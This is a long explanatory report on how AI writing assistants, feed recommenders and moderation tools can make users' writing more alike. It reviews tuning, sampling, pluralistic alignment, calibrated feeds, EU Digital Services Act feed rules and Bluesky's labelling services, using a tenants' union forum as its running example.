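In one test, Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to invent people with a first name, a city of birth and a job. It named more than 10% of them Astrid. Across 10,000 answers, the average share of distinct names, cities and jobs was 24% for the original model, 9% after ordinary tuning and 54% after the new method, with almost no change in quality scores. (The 45.6% gain reported in the paper is the percentage-point difference between the last two figures.) The researchers trained and tested the model on the same single request, so this result doesn't show that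 the variety would carry over to other requests.

A harder test used 5,000 story titles for training and 1,000 new ones for testing. When the model had to list five words for a story, the new method produced 74.6% more different words than ordinary tuning, but quality scores fell by 6.4%. For whole paragraphs, the gain was only 15%. The retrained model supplied only the five words for these paragraphs, and the original Llama wrote the story around them. Widening the high-scoring group to half the range raised the gain to 30% but cut the quality score by 7%. A reward model did all the scoring, so it isn't clear that readers would judge the quality the same way.

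*CreativityNeuro* (2026), which adjusts a trained model's weights directly, also found a smaller effect on longer text. On a test that asks for unrelated words, each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output before the adjustment and about 15% afterwards. On paragraph-length answers, the adjustment reduced repetition by only 5.5%. A developer who wants more varied complaints should therefore test whole complaints.

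### Asking for several answers at once

The union can't retrain a commercial model, but it can change the instructions. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a prompt that asks the model for several answers and a probability for each. The application then picks one answer at random, weighted by those probabilities. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model asked for five jokes about coffee gives one joke a probability of 0.35 and another 0.25, so the application would use the first 35% of the time.

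Asking a model for several openings, each with a probability, can help. A model asked for one opening usually gives the most likely one, but it is very unlikely to write a list that repeats the same opening five times. The stated probabilities are less trustworthy, because the model writes them as part of its answer and nothing guarantees that they match how often it would give each opening.

Verbalized sampling may not need the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used questions with many correct answers to compare verbalized sampling with asking for all the answers. The table shows how much of the full set of answers each model covered when it could list up to 100.

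| Request | GPT-4o | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| List all the answers | 92.8% | 92.4% |
| List all the answers with probabilities | 87.2% | 93.8% |
| Original verbalized-sampling prompt | 77.6% | 89.3% |

Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from asking for a list. Verbalized sampling could still be useful, since it could give much more variety than asking for one answer at a time. But it is a bad way to ask for a legal deadline, because a model asked for five answers may make up four of them.

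### Raising the temperature

Temperature is the setting for randomness. At temperature $T$, a model that would normally choose an option with probability $\pi$ chooses it with a probability proportional to

$$\pi^{1/T}$$

A temperature of $T = 1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher temperatures make them more equal. In the earlier example of preference tuning, three openings had probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04. A temperature of 2 would change these to 0.59, 0.28 and 0.14, and the chance that two members get the same opening would fall from 65% to 44%.

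Raising the temperature can put nonsensical words in a text because the model applies the setting to every word it writes. If the model has a 0.1% chance of choosing a nonsensical word at each step, a 200-word complaint has an 18% chance of containing at least one. If a higher temperature raises the chance to 1% per word, the chance for the whole complaint rises to 87%.

Lanchantin and colleagues found that changing the temperature sharply reduced quality in the test with invented people. A modest increase can still be worthwhile. In an experiment described below, a model that wrote story plots repeated itself at 0.7 but not at 0.9. But much of the problem remains at moderate settings. In *CreativityNeuro*, the models' ten most frequent words made up a quarter of the words they produced, averaged over temperatures from 0.9 to 1.2.

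*PRISM* (2026) criticizes existing methods more generally for rarely letting anyone increase or decrease variety on request. Drafting a complaint letter requires that control, because only some parts of the letter should vary. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with explicit markers for different kinds of answer. If the markers worked reliably on letters, an application could use them to vary the description and omit them for the deadline.

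### Whose views the assistant should express

A model can vary its answers without expressing what any particular user thinks. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to serve people who disagree. An Overton pluralistic model gives the range of reasonable answers in a single reply. (The Overton window is the range of opinions that people accept in public debate.) A steerable model answers from a particular perspective when asked. A distributional model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would.

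The Overton approach suits a tenant who asks whether to withhold rent, because the tenant needs to know the arguments on each side. But if the tenant asks for a letter in their own name demanding a rent cap, the same approach would produce a survey of opinions about rent caps.

The distributional approach protects collective diversity but can misrepresent individuals. Suppose 70% of members want repairs and 30% want a rent cut, and they all type "write a letter about my heating". A distributional assistant would demand repairs in 70% of the letters and a rent cut in the rest, so the council would get an accurate picture of the membership. But the chance that a member gets the right letter is

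$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

An assistant that wrote every letter as a demand for repairs would be right 70% of the time, but none of the letters would show that some members wanted rent cuts. If it asked members what they wanted, it could get every letter right and keep the variety in their demands.

Steerability therefore matters most when users are expressing themselves, provided each user does the steering. An assistant that guesses a user's views from age or nationality would replace the company's norm with a stereotype. Models also have to respond when users steer them, but Claude's advice barely changed when Pourdavood mentioned a country. Training may make models easier to steer. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later method by Sorensen and colleagues, Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on varied valid outputs to give more control over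 style.

### When everyone sees the same five options

Showing each member five openings instead of one may not make the letters more varied. Suppose the five are very different, but all 100 members see the same five in the same order and like the one about the coughing child best. The council then gets 100 letters about coughing children, some from tenants who don't have a child with a cough. The letters are no more varied than if the assistant had offered only that opening, even though each member had a real choice and a test of the assistant's suggestions would have shown plenty of variety.

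Collective diversity depends on whether different members see different options. The table compares four designs, assuming that members have the same tastes and always use the opening they like best.

| What each member sees | Chance that two members use the same opening |
|---|---|
| One opening, the same for everyone | 100% |
| Five openings, the same for everyone | 100% |
| One opening, drawn at random from five | 20% |
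| Five openings, drawn at random from a pool of 50 | About 6% |

The last design gives members both choice and variety, but only a tenth of them will see the opening they would have liked best out of the 50. On average, the best opening a member sees will rank between eighth and ninth. This hardly matters if all 50 are good, but if only ten are, about a third of members will see none of those ten.

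In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, offering writers up to five ideas instead of one did little to restore variety, although a shared list of five would usually produce some because users' tastes differ. Verbalized sampling can have the same problem if the application shows everyone the model's list instead of drawing an answer separately for each user.

In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) tested the remedy by repeating Doshi and Hauser's experiment with a more varied pool of ideas. They had a model invent ten personas with different backgrounds, interests and ways of thinking, then had GPT-4o write 30 story plots as each persona. On a 100-point scale, the average similarity was 82.9 between plots by different personas, 87.4 between plots by the same persona, and 91.0 between 30 plots written from Doshi and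 Hauser's original prompt.

Wan and Kalman then asked 100 people to write stories, and analysed 97 of them. Some writers had no help, some could request one plot, and others could request up to five, all drawn at random from the pool of 300. Similarity to the group's average story was 90.6 without help, 90.1 with one plot and 90.2 with up to five. None of the differences was significant. In Doshi and Hauser's study, by contrast, ideas that came from a single prompt had made stories more alike.

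This is encouraging, but the experiment was too small to be conclusive. Wan and Kalman calculate that it had only a 55% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed. It also had no group that received plots from a single prompt, so the contrast with Doshi and Hauser's result could come from the newer model or the different participants. The analysis covered the stories' similarity and vocabulary, but not whether readers thought they were good.

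Personas can also introduce stereotypes. The most distinctive persona was "Carlos from the Caribbean", a comedy lover whose characters bounced "like lunatics on air-filled streets", and the least distinctive was Elena from North America. A complaint in Carlos's style would stand out at the council, but it would sound no more like the tenant who sent it. Personas are therefore better for suggesting what a member might mention than for writing the letter.

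### Showing writers what is common

Writers can't avoid a common phrase if they don't know it is common. In *Seeing the Hivemind*, Khan and Wester (2026) built a tool that shows writers where a model's answers cluster. It asks the model for 12 answers to the user's request, maps them by meaning, and colours the crowded area yellow. The user can then set a slider for how far the next answer should be from that area.

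The slider works by comparing two models. At each step, the tool takes the larger model's score for every possible next word and subtracts the smaller model's score multiplied by $\lambda$, the slider's value:

$$\text{new score} = \text{larger model's score} - \lambda \times \text{smaller model's score}$$

Words that are likely under both models are therefore penalised the most. The tool also penalises phrases that recur in the 12 answers and blocks words that are very unlikely under the larger model. This block is essential because the subtraction alone produced gibberish. It raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, from about 4.5 for normal output to about 54,000.

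The table shows the results with all the controls on. Distance is how far an answer is from the average of the 12 answers, and relevance is how similar the answer is to the request.

| $\lambda$ | Distance from the usual answer | Relevance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 4.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 12.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 42.8 |
| 1.8 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 72.2 |
| 2.4 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92.2 |

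Khan and Wester report that the tool increased "semantic diversity" by 85% to 167%, but those figures measure distance from the usual answer. If every user moved the same distance in the same direction, they would all arrive at a new common answer. The average difference between outputs is better evidence about homogenization, and it rose by about a fifth on creative tasks, from 0.40 to 0.49.

Sixteen people who regularly used AI for creative tasks also rated the outputs. Despite the higher perplexity, they found the strong setting's outputs more coherent than the ordinary model's (3.9 against 3.5 out of 5) and more useful (3.6 against 3.1). One participant asked, "Why would I write a story that 500 other people already did!" But the participants judged only one output per setting for each task and did no writing with the tool, so the study can't show whether their own work would have become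 more varied.

Before anyone explained the map, only four of the 16 understood that yellow meant common, and six thought it marked the best answers. Someone who made that mistake would aim for the phrases the tool is meant to help them avoid. Khan and Wester suggest plain labels such as "common". The union could also do without a map and tell a member, in a note beside a sentence, that 40 other members opened their letters the same way.

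A stricter approach is to discourage or forbid predictable words. *Nonslop* (Edwards and Togelius, 2026) describes a writing game in which a model suggests the player's next word and the player is supposed to avoid it. In the easy version, using the word sets off screen effects and adds to a visible tally. In the hard version, the game rejects the word and the player has to rephrase. This works in a game about resisting AI, but a writing assistant that rejected predictable words could stop a tenant from writing in a complaint that the flat is cold.

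### Two assistants instead of one

*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* tested whether a pair of specialised assistants would preserve more variety than one general assistant. Each of 247 people wrote a creative essay and an argumentative one. Some worked without AI, some used either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, and some used both in different roles. For the argumentative essay, one model raised counterarguments while the other commented on logic and evidence. The assistants gave feedback of up to 50 words at a time and did not draft the essays.

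The researchers extracted the main ideas from each essay and measured how similar they were across writers. Average similarity was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with the pair. The increase with one assistant was statistically significant, but the difference between one assistant and the pair narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.065$), so the pair's advantage is plausible but not established. Essays improved by 0.33 points out of 5 with one assistant and 0.23 with the pair, and the difference between those gains was not significant.

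Even if the advantage is real, its cause is unclear, because the pair differed from the single assistant in both the number of models and their roles. Giving one model both roles would separate the two explanations, and it would cost the union less than a second vendor. The pair also left more writers overwhelmed or confused. One writer found it "a bit distracting" when suggestions popped up from each model in turn.

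### Where the person contributes

The stage at which a person contributes may matter more than the number of assistants. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* tested this with stories that went through a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. In some chains, a different person did each step. In others, GPT-4 Turbo did every step, or every step except one, which a person did. The experiment involved 333 people and produced 427 versions of stories.

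Stories from all-human chains differed from one another by 0.53 on average, and those from all-AI chains by 0.19. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the creativity of the human stories 4.35 and the AI stories 5.10. The table shows how varied the final stories were when a person did one job in an otherwise automated chain.

| The person's job | Average difference between final stories |
|---|---|
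| Revising | 0.40 |
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Writing the draft | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | 0.21 |

Stories that began with a human plan were at first about as varied as those that began with a human draft, but the model's revisions removed more of the variety that came from human drafts. A person's plan settles what happens in the story, and the model mostly keeps those events as it rewords the text. When AI did every step, 44% of the changes were paraphrases, while people more often cut or transformed parts of the story. Human reviewers added little variety because the model seldom acted on their comments.

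Human revision preserved the most variety because no model edited the text afterwards. Those stories had the lowest average creativity score (4.54), so revision may have reduced quality, but the differences among the four arrangements were not significant. The comparison also unfairly favored revision over planning, because each chain had two rounds of human revision but only one human plan. The study used an old model and only four story prompts, so the exact figures may not apply to a current assistant.

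For the union, this suggests asking members what happened, what they want and how angry they want to sound before the assistant drafts anything. Members should also make the last edit, because if the assistant polishes the letter again, it may remove what they put back.

An assistant that asks questions won't help writers who don't think about the answers. In *How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions (Rather than Problematic AI) Hinder Writers' Idea Generation*, Umarova, Wise and colleagues (2025) had 29 students write one article with an assistant that completed their sentences and another with an assistant that asked them questions. The questions led to somewhat more new ideas, but how actively the students thought made a much bigger difference. Two students collected the questions, sorted them by topic and edited them into prose. One student got a useful idea about city planning from an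 awkward sentence suggested by the autocomplete.

Umarova and colleagues also built a version that detects when a writer is only repeating the assistant's ideas and pauses its suggestions for two minutes. They illustrate it with one student, who produced a similar number of new ideas in much less time. One student is too little evidence to justify pausing a tenant's assistant without permission, but the union could offer the pause as an option.

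### Tools that learn a writer's voice

Some tools try to make the assistant write more like its user. *PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents one for difficult emails. Before drafting, the tool asks, for example, how well the writer knows the recipient and which of them has more power. It then divides the draft into parts, such as the greeting and the justification, and lets the writer change the approach in each. When the writer edits something, the tool asks why and saves the change so the writer can reapply it with one click. Writers can also save all their settings for a type of recipient.

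Sixteen people compared PersonaMail with Gemini and Gmail, using the same underlying model. They rated PersonaMail's first drafts 5.8 out of 7, against 4.3 for Gemini's. When they reused saved settings for later emails, they took about 9 minutes per email instead of 15. Saved edits made up a third of their revisions, including ones labelled "don't be too humble" and "remove the pleasantries".

These ratings may be too favourable, because participants judged their own emails and always used the ordinary assistant first. The later emails also resembled the first one, which made saved settings unusually helpful. More importantly for the union, the study didn't measure whether different people's emails stayed different. PersonaMail might have helped with this, since participants considered about 11 aspects of the situation with it and fewer than three with the ordinary assistant, which gave the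 model more information to make each email different. But two tenants who choose "unfamiliar recipient, more powerful than me, formal" could still get much the same letter.

A writing assistant that saves a user's habits can also preserve bad ones. Yao and colleagues describe someone who apologises too much to senior staff. The tool could save that habit and repeat it with one click, without the person ever considering whether an apology is necessary. They suggest that such tools should occasionally ask users to review what they have saved. Saved settings are also sensitive because they record whom a person fears or wants to impress, so a tenants' union, for example, would have to keep its members' settings from landlords.

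Comparing users with each other is a poor way to detect whether a writing assistant has frozen each user's style. Suppose one tenant's formality is 3 with neighbours and 7 with the council, and another's is 5 and 9. If the tool learns each person's average, the first tenant will write to everyone at 5 and the second at 7. The gap between them is still 2 points, so the group looks as diverse as before, but neither tenant now changes tone for the reader. This could even make them easier for a program to identify from their writing. The union should therefore check whether each member's letters still vary from one recipient to another.

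Stereotyping produces a different pattern. If the tool guesses what it doesn't know about a user from their age or nationality, the writing of users in the same group will become more alike, and the groups may move further apart. Learning from the user's earlier letters avoids this, provided they were written without AI. Learning from accepted drafts is riskier, because a user who leaves a sentence unchanged may like it or may just be in a hurry.

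### A check before release

The union can choose between designs by testing whole letters from real members. It should randomly assign each member to one of the versions or to a group without AI, with the same mix of housing problems in every group. Before it sees any results, it should set minimums for diversity, quality and user choice. It could measure diversity by the effective number of demands and the variance in style. For quality, housing inspectors who don't know which version produced a letter could judge whether they can act on it. For user choice, members could say whether the letter expresses what they meant, then choose between it and an unlabelled draft from the current assistant.

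Suppose the minimums are 3.3 effective demands, 85% of letters that inspectors could act on, and 90% of members who say the letter expresses what they meant. The test might give these made-up results:

| Version | Effective number of demands | Inspectors could act on it | Members said it expressed what they meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.6 | 70% | 96% |
| Current assistant | 2.4 | 90% | 74% |
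| Higher temperature | 3.7 | 61% | 66% |
| Demands drawn at random to match the membership | 3.6 | 90% | 58% |
| Assistant that asks first, then drafts | 3.5 | 89% | 94% |

Only the assistant that asks first meets all three minimums. A union that measured only diversity would choose the higher temperature, and one that measured both diversity and quality would choose the random demands, which are wrong for many of the members who send them.

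A small test can easily miss a loss of diversity. Wan and Kalman estimate that even their simple comparison of three groups would have needed about 165 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference they saw. The union should therefore pass a version only if the whole margin of error lies above the minimum, not merely because the test finds no significant loss.

If most members prefer the current assistant's draft to the new version's, even after learning that the current assistant makes complaints more alike, the union should keep it available, because they may want to sound like everyone else. The union could still make the new version the default and let members switch with one click. It should also repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model, since the updated model may respond differently to the same instructions.

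## Redesigning feeds and moderation

The recommender on the tenants' union's forum ranks blunt posts higher, and the classifier removes some harmless ones. A better writing assistant wouldn't change either of these. The union could change how the forum ranks and screens posts for everyone, or let members make some of those choices themselves.

### Re-ranking a feed

A recommender that fills a feed with the posts a member is most likely to click can drop one of that member's interests entirely. Suppose a member reads about heating two-thirds of the time and about rent the other third. If every heating post scores higher than every rent post, the member sees only heating. Re-ranking the posts after they are scored corrects this. A simple version lowers a post's score if it resembles posts already in the list, using the same rule for every member.

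In 2018 Harald Steck, a researcher at Netflix, proposed a version that adapts to each person, called calibrated recommendations. Someone who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films should get a list that is about 70% romance and 30% action. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, review 53 papers on the idea. In its usual form, the program looks for the list that maximises

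$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{i} s_i \;-\; \lambda \sum_g p_g \ln\frac{p_g}{q_g}$$

where $s_i$ is the predicted score of each post in the list, $p_g$ is topic $g$'s share of the member's past reading, and $q_g$ is its share of the list. The second sum is the KL divergence again, which is zero when the list matches the member's history. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the match matters. Checking every possible list would take too long, so the program usually picks one post at a time from the 100 or so with the highest scores.

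Suppose the heating posts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the rent posts score 0.6 and 0.5, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The table shows the value of the whole list if the program adds the best remaining post on each topic. (The calculation mixes 1% of the member's history into the list's shares, as Steck suggested, because the formula breaks down if a topic is missing.)

| Place in the feed | Value if it adds heating | Value if it adds rent | Choice |
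|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.18 | −1.05 | Heating (0.9) |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.72 | Rent (0.6) |
| Third | 1.15 | 0.89 | Heating (0.8) |

The scores in this list add up to 2.3, compared with 2.4 for three heating posts, and even that small loss may not be real. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) analyses a simple model in which a person is in the mood for one genre at a time and watches only one film. The best list for that person is already calibrated, because another romance film is little use to someone who wants action tonight.

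Calibration matches a feed to a user's past clicks, which partly reflect what an earlier ranking showed. It can make a list less varied for someone who has only read about one topic, and it could prolong a harmful pattern. In November 2026 the European Commission objected, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, that the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more TikTok recommends it, even when the videos are about sadness or body image. A feed calibrated to that history would keep showing them. The union could give old clicks less weight and reserve some places for posts outside a member's usual topics.

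### Varied lists that overlap

Suppose a second member does two-thirds of their reading about rent, and their scores are the reverse of the first member's. Before calibration, one member sees three heating posts and the other sees three rent posts, so their lists don't overlap. After calibration, the first gets the two best heating posts and the best rent post, and the second gets the two best rent posts and the best heating post. Each list is more varied than before, but the two members now share two of their three posts, which is another example of the diversity paradox.

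Some overlap between feeds is good for a union because it helps members learn about one another's problems. If the union wants to limit overlap, the ranking has to account for other members' lists, for example by lowering the scores of posts that most members have already seen. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach describe a method by Seymen and colleagues that fills one place in everyone's list, measures how well all the lists match their users' histories, and then fills the next place. This method considers all users together but doesn't directly reward differences between them. The union would have to measure the overlap between pairs of members' feeds as well as the variety within each feed.

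### Feeds that users choose

The union could also let members choose between rankings. On Bluesky, anyone can publish a feed. Each time a user opens one, Bluesky requests a ranked list of posts from the feed's server and puts no limits on what the list contains (*Paper Skygest*, 2026).

In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) examined 88,302 of these feeds and interviewed 24 people who run them. Nearly 40,000 of the feeds had no likes. Among the rest, the median was 3 likes, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. The feeds had about 1.3 million likes in total, so at most about 4% of Bluesky's 31.8 million active accounts had liked one. More people may use the feeds, because a person can read or pin one without liking it.

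Bluesky depends on unpaid hobbyists for its independent feeds. Most use a few outside tools to collect posts by keyword, and Bluesky doesn't give them detailed data about what their readers do. Still, an independent feed can favour people who would rank low by popularity. One art feed, for example, shows only work by people with few followers.

Few people use optional controls on other platforms either. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) cites company documents released in US lawsuits against Meta and TikTok, which show that often fewer than 2% of minors used tools such as screen-time limits and parental controls. Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't turn on reminders to take a break. These tools are meant to reduce use of the platforms, so they may be less appealing than a choice of feed.

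People who leave their feed settings alone may still be unhappy with the default. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) reports a small study in which some participants hadn't expected the settings to help, some couldn't find them, and one didn't know they existed. In a 2024 YouGov survey of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland, 61% wanted platforms to stop profiling users by default and 9% were opposed, according to People v. Big Tech, the campaign group that commissioned it. But people who tell a pollster they dislike profiling may not be willing to give up a feed they enjoy. Instead of relying on inertia, the union could ask each member once which feed they want and save the answer.

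### The feed option in European law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes some of this compulsory. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors in their rankings and, if they offer several feeds, to make the control for switching "directly and easily accessible". Article 25 bans designs that manipulate users or make it hard for them to choose freely. The union's forum is far too small for Article 38 to apply, but disputes over that article show how a platform can offer a choice that few people will make.

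In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in a case brought by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, explains that when people chose a feed without profiling, Facebook and Instagram switched them back to the profiled one whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. The court ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choice and make the option easy to find. Meta made the changes in January 2026, although about 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal, in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance. Meta still denies breaking the law and has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court.

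Other platforms vary in how easily people can turn off recommendation algorithms. *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms*, a guide from the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, gives Pinterest 1 out of 5 because it didn't seem to have an off switch. It gives 5 out of 5 to LinkedIn, which lets people turn recommendations off temporarily or permanently. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, has filed a complaint that YouTube's option is hard to reach. EDRi says people who do find it get a blank screen and lose their watch history. The audits that the DSA requires may miss such problems. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) found that the audit reports for Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical and overlooked how people experience the controls.

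There don't seem to be good public figures on how many Europeans use the option. The Next Web's *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* calls adoption "modest" but gives no number. The Dutch order could show how much the design matters, because only Dutch users have the persistent setting. If many more people there choose the feed without profiling, the old design was probably discouraging them from doing so.

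Adam Mosseri, the head of Meta's Instagram, objected to unranked feeds, telling reporters that engagement falls by up to 50%, satisfaction drops sharply, and posts from companies and publishers take over. The Next Web replies that professional accounts post so much partly because the ranking rewarded them for it. In an experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues, which *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) summarises, people with chronological feeds used the platforms less and saw less uncivil content but more political and untrustworthy content.

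Removing profiling doesn't necessarily make users' feeds more different. A list of the most popular videos doesn't rely on profiling, but it shows everyone the same thing. A chronological feed of the accounts each person follows is more likely to keep feeds different.

### Filters and labels

Users can also control some moderation themselves. Meta and TikTok let people list words or hashtags they don't want to see, as DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* describes. These filters are crude, so someone who hides "clown" to avoid insults will also miss a post about a clown at a children's party.

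Bluesky has a more flexible system, in which anyone can run a labelling service and users choose which ones to subscribe to. A service attaches labels such as "rude" to posts, and each user's app hides posts with that label, covers them with a warning, or shows them with a badge. One feed creator runs a service that labels AI-generated images. Bluesky's own service applies to everyone by default. According to Bluesky's description of its moderation architecture, the other services add to it.

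Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, agreed with 83.7% of the default service's labels on a sample of 1,000 labelled posts. In 1,000 random posts, however, the service had labelled only 22.2% of those they considered harmful. The 22.2% figure is less certain, because a random sample probably contains few harmful posts. The median delay in applying a label was 7 seconds for "porn" but 8.4 days for "rude", so someone who hides rude posts will often see them before they are labelled.

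In October 2025 Bluesky began putting replies it judged toxic, spammy or off-topic behind an extra click, unless the reader followed the author. Bluesky (2026) reports that daily complaints about antisocial behaviour then fell by about 79%. This suggests that readers saw much less abuse, but not necessarily that people wrote less of it, since readers can't report a reply they never open.

### Rules for each community

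The union could let different parts of the forum set their own rules. A thread for venting might allow the word "clown", while a thread for drafting letters to the council might not. Bluesky's feed creators already do something similar. Several art feeds ban AI-generated images, and the creator of an academic feed told Zhou and colleagues that they felt like a librarian who keeps the place "as presentable and welcoming as possible". Local rules can encourage people to take part, as in the Reddit experiment where displaying a forum's rules brought in more newcomers.

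Separate rules could also split the forum into groups that no longer talk to one another. The risk is smaller if posts stay in a shared pool. On Bluesky the same post can appear in many feeds, and the creator of a board-game feed said strangers joined the community after the feed picked up their posts by keyword. But people who used the feeds in the Bluesky language study wrote more like those feeds, so groups could plausibly still drift apart somewhat. The union could keep one common section, with one set of rules, for matters that affect everyone, such as a vote on a rent strike.

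### Choosing whose judgment counts

A community that agrees on a rule may still disagree about which posts break it. Developers usually settle this by taking a majority vote among the people who label the training data, so the classifier learns the view of the largest group. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a model to predict how each individual labeller would score a new comment. The designer then sets the make-up of a 12-person jury, for example by race, gender or politics. The model fills the seats with labellers who match, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and takes the median.

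Suppose speakers of a dialect see a post as a joke and score it 0 for toxicity, while everyone else scores it 2, and the forum flags anything that averages more than 1. A jury of 12 with three dialect speakers averages 1.5 and flags the post, while one with seven averages 0.83 and leaves it up. The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision, which for the first jury is giving three more seats to dialect speakers.

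The model's predictions of individual labellers' scores were off by an average of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. For Black labellers, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only each labeller's group memberships had an error of 0.81, so treating labellers as individuals accounted for much of the improvement.

Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators from sites such as Discord and Reddit to choose juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original data implied, and changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. That shows how much the choice of labellers matters, but not that the new decisions were better. The method also doesn't determine who should be on the jury. The union could ask its members and publish the answer, which it couldn't easily do with a majority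 vote hidden in somebody else's training data.

### Moderators that read the rules

A language model can apply a community's rules more directly than a general toxicity classifier such as Perspective, which gives a post the same score on every site. The model receives the forum's written rules along with the post and judges whether the post breaks them. If the rules allow insults about landlords but not about other members, it can leave up a post that calls a landlord a clown and flag one that calls a member a clown. It can also read earlier messages, which may show that "I'll kill him" was a joke. Changing a rule requires editing a sentence instead of relabelling thousands of posts to retrain a classifier.

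The rules still leave room for interpretation, and the model's own norms affect how it interprets them. If many forums use the same model, they may share its misreadings even though their rules differ. An update could also change how strictly the model applies a rule that nobody has edited, much as Jigsaw's unannounced updates did with Perspective.

It isn't clear that such moderators make fewer errors with dialects. A rule can tell the model not to penalise a dialect, but the model still has to understand the dialect. The guard models that Sabadin and colleagues tested flagged many harmless sentences, which is a reason for caution, but the test didn't cover dialect. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compares language models with Bluesky's labels for rude, intolerant and threatening posts. Agreement with those labels wouldn't reveal a bias that the models shared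 with Bluesky's moderators.

The union could test this by asking members to write the same acceptable messages in both standard language and dialect. It would give both versions to its old classifier and the language model, then compare how often each flags only the dialect version.

### What users can't decide for each other

Members can decide whether to see swearing because they are the ones who read it, but a threat can harm someone other than its readers. Suppose someone posts their landlord's home address and suggests that others visit him. If 95% of the forum's 2,000 members have filters that hide the post, 100 people still see it. The landlord can't protect himself by changing his own settings, so the forum has to remove the post for everyone.

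Abuse aimed at a member also needs a common rule, because others can still read it and join in after the target hides it. Bluesky lets users choose how to treat a "rude" label, but they can't opt out of removals, and it permanently bans people after one violation if that violation poses an immediate danger in the real world. It also runs labelling services to meet governments' legal demands in five countries, and people who connect from those countries can't change the settings. These services had issued few labels in the data that Singh and colleagues collected: 68 for Germany, 31 for Turkey and 16 for Brazil.

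Under the DSA, platforms must tell users why they removed or restricted a post, including whether software made the decision. All but small platforms must also handle complaints, and they can't let software alone decide the outcome. Platforms send their reasons to a public database, but Singh and colleagues cite studies that found limited reporting and too little information about the posts concerned. A statement that quoted "I swear I'll kill him" and the rule against threats would help the tenant more than one that said the post "violated community standards", because it would show which sentence to delete.

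Bluesky used to delete user-made lists with abusive titles, and their creators lost all their work. Now it hides the list from everyone except its creator, who can change the title and ask Bluesky to restore it. The union could do the same with some posts. The forum could hide the tenant's post from everyone else until the tenant removes the threat, then restore it with the word "clown" still in it.
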